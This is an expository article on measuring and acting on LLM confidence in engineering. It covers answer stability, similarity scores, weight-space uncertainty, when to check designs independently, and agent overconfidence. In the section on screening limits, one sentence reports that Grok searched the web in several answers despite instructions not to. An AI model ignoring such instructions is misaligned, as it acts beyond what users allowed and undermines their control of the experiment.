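Training-data coverage is a weak signal for judging individual answers. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the phrases in a question appeared in a model's training data. On open questions, the counts had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the average log-probability of the answer did better. Combining the two brought modest gains that varied between datasets. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models had no advantage on cause-and-effect questions drawn from text they had trained on. But those models were mostly guessing at random, so the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage.

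### A screening question and five repeats

In a 2026 follow-up, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, Jadair replaced the three scores with a procedure that any user can carry out.

1. **Screen.** Turn web search off and ask a simple question on the same topic whose answer is easy to check. If the model declines to answer, don't use it for that topic.
2. **Repeat.** Turn web search on and ask the real question five times, each in a new session with the model's memory of earlier chats switched off. The more the answers vary, the less accurate they are likely to be.

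Jadair tested the procedure on eight sports leagues, from America's National Football League to a Finnish women's basketball league. The main question was how many hours each league played in total during the season that ended in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists this figure, so a model has to find the number of games and multiply by the length of a game. Jadair worked out the correct answers by hand and dropped two other leagues where this was impossible.

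Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered the question five times per league in each of two runs, for 320 answers. The screening question asked for the winning score in a league's final game. Asking it about five years produced another 320 answers, for a total of 640.

For an answer $a$ and a true value $t$,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|a-t|}{t}$$

For five answers with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

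$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{s}{m}$$

Each group of five answers gave one data point, for 64 in all. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in average accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Predictor | Data points | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 64 | 0.02 |
| Stability | 64 | 0.94 |
| Stability, after screening | 52 | 0.995 |

The models were usually close. Of the 320 main answers, 93% were more than 90% accurate and 79% were more than 98% accurate. Stated confidence didn't identify the exceptions. Gemini gave a confidence of 90% to one answer that was off by almost 30%.

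Before screening, the five points farthest from the line all came from the two leagues with the least web coverage. For four of these points, the answers were more stable than their accuracy justified, in some cases because the model had repeatedly overestimated the number of games. Screening removed the 12 points for which the model had declined to answer the simpler question and kept the rest, whether or not that answer was correct.

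Jadair fitted the line to the first half of the data and tested it on the second half, after screening. The predictions were off by 0.3% on average and 3.6% at most. However, both halves used the same question about the same eight leagues, and Grok was the only new model in the second half. The test therefore shows that the result is repeatable, but not that it extends to other questions.

Jadair describes the work as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them, and notes that the two measures apply only to numerical answers.

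### How much of the correlation is built in

Accuracy and stability are calculated from the same five numbers, so they can be correlated even if stability is not evidence of knowledge. The table shows some invented cases.

| Five answers | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| Four correct, one 10% too low | 98% | 95% |
| Four correct, one 30% too low | 94% | 86% |
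| One correct, two 10% too low, two 10% too high | 92% | 90% |
| All 30% too low | 70% | 100% |

When four answers are correct and one is wrong, the wrong answer lowers both measures simply because of how they are calculated. If that answer is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% too low, the four resulting points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an $R^2$ above 0.999. Most of the answers in Jadair's experiment were nearly correct, so many of the points probably followed this pattern.

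Only the last row goes against it. A set of consistently wrong answers would fall far from the line, so the high $R^2$ shows that such sets were rare after screening. This agrees with the consistency hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than an $R^2$ of 0.995 makes it look, because it depends on excluding 12 points and covers only one type of question.

Average accuracy is also not quite what a user needs. If four of five answers are correct and the fifth is 30% too low, the average accuracy is 94%, even though the most common answer is exactly right and no single answer is 94% accurate.

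The screen works less well when a model guesses instead of refusing to answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered the screening question for every league and every year covered by its training, sometimes incorrectly, so the screen could not exclude it from any league. Grok searched the web for three of its 16 answers about 2025, despite instructions not to. A refusal doesn't prove that the training data lacked the answer, since Calderon and colleagues showed that models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

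None of the 640 questions was about engineering, and the accuracy formula would be misleading for many engineering questions. If the correct answer is clause 9, an answer of clause 6 counts as 67% accurate. If the correct answer is a 16-millimetre bolt, an answer of 12 millimetres counts as 75% accurate, although the smaller bolt has only about half the area to carry the load.

The screening question would matter too. Almost any model can give the tensile strength of a class 10.9 bolt from memory, so a correct answer is little evidence that it knows the fatigue clause. Asking for a neighbouring clause number would be a better test, but an engineer with the code open to check the answer could look up the fatigue clause directly. The procedure makes more sense for an estimate that is slow to check, such as the fatigue life of the joint.

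### Worked prompts from the nuclear industry

Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, tried a similar approach on nuclear engineering questions. Working at Idaho National Laboratory, they put three questions to an assistant based on GPT-4o, each in three different wordings. They compared the answers using cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts. For two lists $u$ and $v$,

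$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none.

| Question | Similarity of the answers | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| What are trash racks for? | 85–88% | All the answers agreed that they keep debris out of the cooling water |
| How stiff is the alloy Inconel 690? | 63–95% | The answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals |
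| How does stress affect the time operators take? | 77–79% | The answers were correct for common situations but incomplete |

On the stiffness question, word counts had the same weakness as other measures of word overlap. Two answers were 95% similar although they gave different numbers. The third was only 63–65% similar to them, mainly because it added advice to consult a data sheet.

All three values are reasonable at room temperature, but the alloy's stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C). None of the prompts gave a temperature, and none of the answers mentioned that it was missing. By Jadair's measure, the three answers have a stability of 99%. If the part had to work at 2,000°F, their average accuracy would be 34%. A screening question wouldn't help, because the model gives accurate answers about the alloy. When the researchers asked which factor mattered most,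 it correctly named temperature.

The answers about stress had a similar gap. All three included the claim that stress slows operators down but omitted that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and commit more errors. The similarity scores did not reflect this omission, which Lybeck and colleagues noticed because they knew the subject. They suggest asking the model what further information it needs.

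They also asked for the five best publications on "micro reactors". One of the books in the answer had the wrong editor, and another didn't seem to exist. The listed publications were about small devices for chemical processing, but someone in the nuclear industry would more likely mean a small power reactor.

Lybeck and colleagues recommend asking the differently worded questions in a single conversation, as most users would. They acknowledge that earlier answers may influence later ones, which could inflate the agreement. Jadair used separate sessions because leaving the memory feature on had made the answers artificially consistent. An engineer who wants evidence from repeated answers should also use separate sessions.

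The three questions are illustrations, not a test of how well similarity predicts errors.

### Uncertainty in the network's weights

Engineers who work with simulations usually vary the model itself as well as the question. Highfield describes how a team led by Peter Coveney tested CovidSim, the epidemic model that influenced Britain's first lockdown. The team chose 60 of the program's 940 parameters, ran it thousands of times with different plausible values, and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Three of these, including the time between infection and becoming infectious, accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average predicted death toll was almost double the figure in the modellers' published report, which came from a single run.

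Experts could judge which values were plausible because each parameter stood for something real. The weights of a neural network have no such meaning, and there are far more of them. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) adapted the approach to neural networks.

1. **Find the sensitive directions.** A direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. The method finds the few directions in which a small change most increases the network's error on its training data.
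2. **Set the range.** For direction $j$, the variance of the changes is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how steeply the error rises, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and $\beta$ sets how much the data count.

3. **Sample.** The method changes the trained weights at random within these ranges, runs the network each time, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

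The choice of $\beta$ matters most. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, $\beta$ grows with the number of training examples, $N$. Suppose $\sigma_0^2$ is 1 and $\beta\lambda_j$ is 4 for a single example. With 1,000 examples, the variance falls to 1/4,001, so the weights hardly move. Edeling and Coveney leave out the factor $N$, which keeps the variance at 1/5. They then add directions until the 90% ranges contain at least 90% of the results in a calibration set.

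| Task | Directions needed with the usual $\beta$ | Directions needed with the proposed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, 50 examples | 31 | 2 |
| Artificial curve, 1,000 examples | 43 | 2 |
| Strength of concrete | More than 50 | 3 |

The test on concrete is close to what an engineer needs. A network with about a million weights predicted compressive strength from eight properties of the mixture, and the method put error bars on each prediction. But the researchers used 90% of the 1,030 mixtures for training and the rest to choose the number of directions, which left none for testing the error bars independently.

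Using so few directions also has drawbacks. In the artificial example, the error bars were about as wide with 50 data points as with 1,000, whereas an engineer would expect more data to narrow them. Edeling and Coveney accept that the usual $\beta$ isn't wrong and that theirs defines a different quantity. Their method also varies only the combinations of weights that the data determine best. Other combinations hardly affect predictions for familiar inputs, but they could matter for unfamiliar ones, where an engineer most needs a warning.

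Of the networks Edeling and Coveney tested, the most similar to a chatbot has 1.6 million weights and writes the formulas of molecules one symbol at a time. With its weights unchanged, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were valid. With the proposed $\beta$, the number fell to 6,863 when the method varied the weights along one direction and to 4,435 when it varied them along three. Edeling and Coveney call this only a sensitivity study. The network was already reasonably well calibrated, so they didn't expect the method to improve its predictions.

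They also stress that the method explores only weights close to those of one trained network, although quite different weights might fit the data equally well. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work, and Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) proposes a simpler approximation for large language models. It assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. If each weight has variance $s^2$, the variance of a prediction is approximately $s^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ lists how much the prediction changes with each weight. The method doesn't need to search for sensitive directions or use training data, which companies rarely release. Like other white-box methods, it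 requires access to the weights.

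## Whether to score the model's answer or check the design independently

An engineer who has a score for a recommended bolt still has to decide whether to verify it with an independent calculation before using it. Some would use scores to decide which answers need review, while others hold that a design needs verification however confident the model is. Much of the disagreement is about how serious an error would be, how much effort a check takes, and how precisely anyone can know the model's error rate.

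### When a score can replace a check

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability $p$, an error would cost $L$, and a check costs $C$ and always finds the error in time. Skipping the check has an expected cost of $pL$, so it makes sense only if

$$pL < C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C}{L}$$

If a failed joint would cost 1,000,000 dollars and a check costs 500, skipping the check is worthwhile only if the probability of error is below 0.05%. At 99% confidence, even if perfectly calibrated, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars, or 20 times the cost of the check. Comparing the expected loss with the cost of checking is a version of Chow's rule from 1970, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes as optimal for a single decision, provided the score is calibrated. The lowest calibration error that Damani and colleagues achieved on HotpotQA was three percentage points, which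 is 60 times the 0.05% threshold.

Showing that an error rate is below 0.05% takes a lot of evidence. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 0.0005$, this gives 5,990 trials without an error, or about 9,500 with one error. Jadair's test of five repeated answers had 64 data points, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate was below about 4.6%. A conformal filter would need at least 1,999 checked answers to aim for an error rate of 0.05%, and its guarantee would still hold only on average across questions.

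Like a calibration set, the trials have to resemble the engineer's future questions, and answers count only if they score above the cut-off. A new version of the model may need new trials. Since $p = C/L$, about $3L/C$ trials are needed, and checking them all costs about $3L$, or 3 million dollars here, whatever a single check costs. A company that already checks every design collects this evidence at little extra cost, but would never collect it if it relied on scores from the start.

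The requirement is much easier to meet when errors cost little to correct. If correcting a wrong clause number in an internal note costs 200 dollars and checking the number costs 20, the threshold is 10%, and 29 trials without an error would be enough.

### Having the model write the equations

Some engineers would want a check even if the error rate were known to be low. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, argue that justifying the use of AI in engineering takes validation, traceability and accountability as well as predictive performance. Their article came from a conference round table and reports no experiment, but the point about traceability is sound. A confidence of 99.99% doesn't show what load the bolt has to carry or why 12 millimetres is enough, so nobody can revise the decision when the load changes.

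*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to design a small quadcopter and a line-following robot. The task was to choose one part of each type, such as a motor and a battery, from catalogues that allowed about 77 billion combinations for the quadcopter and 22 trillion for the other robot.

In the direct method, GPT-5.5 chose the parts itself. It made five attempts at each of three goals (low cost, high speed and large payload) for each robot, producing 30 designs. The researchers could not confirm that any of them were feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked a property needed for the check, often the power a motor can sustain.

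The alternative uses GPT-5.5 to describe the problem and leaves the choice of parts to other software.

1. **Draft.** GPT-5.5 writes equations, constraints and objectives, using the requirements and the properties listed in the catalogues.
2. **Inspect.** An engineer corrects the equations, adds missing constraints and replaces guesses with measured values.
3. **Solve.** A conventional optimisation program finds designs that satisfy every constraint and that no other design beats on one objective without losing on another.

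The final quadcopter model has 34 constraints. One of them requires a flight time of at least ten minutes:

$$t = \frac{\alpha E}{P_h + P_a} \geq 600 \text{ seconds}$$

Here $E$ is the battery's listed energy, $\alpha$ is the share of that energy the quadcopter can use, $P_h$ is the power needed to hover, and $P_a$ is a fixed 5 watts. Suppose the battery holds 18 watt-hours and hovering takes 85 watts. With the model's value of $\alpha = 0.8$, the flight lasts 576 seconds and the design fails. With $\alpha = 1$, it lasts 720 seconds and the design passes. The engineer can see the assumption about $\alpha$ in the equation, but would have no reason to look for it if the model gave only a direct recommendation.

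The comparison favours the explicit method, because the researchers judged the direct designs by equations that GPT-5.5 had not seen when it chose the parts. Some of the rejected designs might work in practice, but an engineer would have to write similar equations to find out.

The bolt question suits the same treatment. The alternating stress in a preloaded bolt is approximately

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\Phi\,\Delta F}{2A}$$

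where $\Delta F$ is the range of the changing load, $\Phi$ is the share of it that the bolt carries, and $A$ is the bolt's stress area. If $\Phi$ is 0.2 and the load varies by 40 kilonewtons, the stress is about 47 megapascals in a 12-millimetre bolt and 25 in a 16-millimetre one. The engineer can then compare these figures with the fatigue limit in the design code. Nobody can evaluate this equation without a load, so the gap in the prompt becomes obvious.

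### Retrieving a part or naming the conflict

Sometimes no design meets the requirements, and a model that always produces an answer will recommend one anyway. *A Property-Registry Contract for Retrieve-or-Refuse Thermal-Mechanical Lattice Search* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can report that no solution exists. It searches for lattices, which are repeating open structures that engineers use to make parts light or control how heat flows through them. Its catalogue combines 1,397 lattice cells with 19 materials, with the stiffness and heat conduction of every cell computed by physical simulation.

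The language model only translates the engineer's request into constraints on a fixed list of properties. An ordinary program then searches the catalogue. If nothing fits, the program returns the smallest sets of conflicting requirements and how far the engineer would have to relax them.

For example, an engineer might ask for a zinc-coated bolt no wider than 12 millimetres, of property class 8.8 or lower, with a preload of at least 50 kilonewtons. A 12-millimetre bolt of class 8.8 has a proof load of about 49 kilonewtons, so no bolt qualifies. The limits on width, class and preload form a minimal conflict, because dropping any one of them would let a bolt meet the other two. The coating requirement isn't part of the conflict. Knowing which requirements conflict helps the engineer much more than a low confidence score would.

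In a test of 64 requests already written as constraints, the system found a match for all 48 that had one and refused all 16 that didn't. Two search methods that treated the constraints as preferences returned entries that broke stated limits on cost or density. In another test, applying the suggested relaxations to 216 impossible requests made all of them solvable.

These results show that the search works, but they provide little evidence about the translation step. The language model can still give a constraint the wrong threshold or leave one out, and the search would then correctly solve the wrong problem. The tests of translation used only requests generated from templates, not engineers' own writing. The system also diagnoses conflicts among at most eight constraints, and its material properties are nominal handbook values, which 3D-printed parts may not reach.

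A simulator can also check designs that aren't in any catalogue. *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign* (Song, Michalek and McComb, 2026) used language models to guide the redesign of an electric car's battery pack, while a simulator from Argonne National Laboratory evaluated each candidate. The combination used 80% fewer simulator runs than conventional optimisation and found feasible designs just as often. It also tripled the share of optimisation runs that ended close to the best known design. Here the model's engineering knowledge reduces the amount of checking needed, and its confidence plays no part in accepting a design.

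### Gaps in checks and the use of scores for review

A check can be wrong too. Wilhelm and colleagues guarantee that a design satisfies the equations, not that the robot will work. An expert independently wrote a second set of equations for the line-following robot. Only 29 of the 69 best designs from the expert's equations clearly met the constraints in the equations written with GPT-5.5, and only 7 of the 34 best designs from the GPT-5.5 equations met the expert's constraints. The two sets disagreed most about battery life, because the expert assumed that the robot could use all of the battery's listed energy.

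The equations also changed a lot during inspection. Of 43 designs accepted as optimal under an early version, 19 broke a constraint in the final version. An engineer who had stopped at the early version would have had a formal guarantee for all 43. If neither the engineer nor the language model includes the effect of lubrication on a bolt's tightening torque, the solver's check will omit it too.

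Engineers also can't check everything, and scores can help them choose what to check. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues scored, 28 of every 100 claims were wrong, and the lower-scoring half contained about 23 of those errors. Someone who checked a random half would expect to find 14.

Confidence alone gives the wrong order, however, because errors differ in cost. The figures in this table are invented.

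| Statement | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong (dollars) | Expected loss | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bolt should be 12 millimetres wide | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| The fatigue check is in the cited clause | 70% | 200 | 140 | 20 |
| Rolled threads resist fatigue better | 5% | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The engineer should check the first two statements and can skip the third. A list sorted by confidence would put the bolt size last, although it matters most.

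Dividing the work this way settles most of the dispute. An engineer should verify any design whose failure would be very expensive, since no published score comes close to justifying the risk of skipping that check. Scores can then help the engineer decide how to divide the remaining time among claims whose errors would be less expensive. Some of that time should go to checking randomly chosen high-scoring claims, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that the model repeats with confidence or learn how common they are.

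### How people act on displayed confidence

Scores can direct review only if people respond to them sensibly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

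With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an engineer with access to the design code.

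Kapoor and colleagues gave 181 people a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. Participants tended to follow the model when a trained confidence score was high and to ignore scores generated at random. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy. The researchers call this result preliminary, and they had only about 20 people for each type of score they compared.

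Scoring each part of an answer may have side effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web and follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

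Colouring uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for the whole answer or for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and step-level scores also made them less likely to check outside sources. No display reliably improved accuracy. An engineer who sees a score beside each claim might likewise rely on the scores instead of looking things up. However, each display used a different method and graphic, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in their effects.

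Other experiments suggest that displayed confidence changes behaviour more easily than it improves decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when an AI system's certainty was high, whether or not they saw an explanation. In a 400-person trial described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), highlighting uncertain words and two other interventions reduced overreliance in some settings but generally didn't help people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

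Showing people the evidence may work better than asking the model for more explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), retrieved passages and model-written explanations both helped people judge answers more efficiently than a full document alone. The explanations made people rely more on the AI and miss errors, while the passages made them rely on it less, sometimes too much less. To help people check the clause number, an interface could show the relevant page of the code beside the claim.

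### When a model works in several steps

A model working as an agent might read the load from a specification, calculate the stress, choose a bolt and place an order. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a misread load affects every later step.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways uncertainty spreads into three levels, according to who or what uses it. At the first level, it stays within one request to the model, for example when low confidence makes the model stop early. At the second, another part of the software uses it, perhaps to repeat a search. At the third, it reaches people or an organisation's records.

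The paper's example is an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks about buying a laptop for a contractor, but the retrieved rules cover only employees. The software can search again or draft an answer, and it uses the model's confidence in the draft to decide whether to involve a human reviewer. The employee then sees a warning that the policy coverage looks incomplete. After many such cases, an auditor may see a record showing that questions about contractors often need review.

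The signal's meaning changes along the way, from confidence in a draft, to a warning about missing information, to evidence about the whole service. In the bolt example, a confidence of 0.9 that the agent read the load correctly could end up beside the final recommendation, where an engineer would take it as confidence in the bolt. If the software drops the signal between steps, a reviewer at the end can't recover it.

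Multiplying the confidence of each step assumes the steps are independent, as multiplying Jadair's three scores did. In an example from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, two steps depend on the same coin flip. If both need heads, multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, the true chance is zero. The estimate for the whole task can therefore be miscalibrated even when the confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated.

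The correct calculation uses $\lambda_t$, the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step succeeded. If no later step can repair an error, the chance that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

With a 1% chance of failure at each step, a 50-step task succeeds only 61% of the time. To keep the total error rate below 0.05% over 20 equally risky steps, each step would need an error rate below about 0.0025%. Showing that a single step meets this limit would take about 120,000 trials without an error.

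*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also tests how well agents predict their own success. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, two small models had up to 50 steps to finish a task and stated their chance of success at each step. A planning program supplied with the simulation counted a step as an error if it took the agent further from its goal.

| Result | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
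|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated minus actual success rate, steps 1–10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Stated minus actual success rate, steps 41–50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| AUROC of the stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of a prediction from the step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Stated confidence in the action at the first error | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Tasks completed despite an error | 10% | 8% |

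Both models were far too confident late in the task. Easy tasks finish early, so most of those still running after 40 steps will fail, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough. The number of steps taken predicted success better than the models' own estimates did. Llama's estimates ranked tasks worse than random guessing would, because it tended to give higher estimates when it was going to fail.

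Averages can hide this pattern. When Qwen2.5-32B answered HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, its confidence estimates were 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at later steps almost unchanged. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, with a calibration error of 0.248.

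In ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through the task for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. A threshold on stated confidence would have to be above about 0.85 to catch a typical first error, and at that level it would also interrupt many correct steps.

An error is more serious when it can no longer be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person. Two steps with the same chance of error can therefore need different amounts of checking. The bolt agent could read specifications and compare sizes without interruption, but the engineer should verify the load and the stress calculation before the agent places the order, and certainly before anyone installs the bolt.
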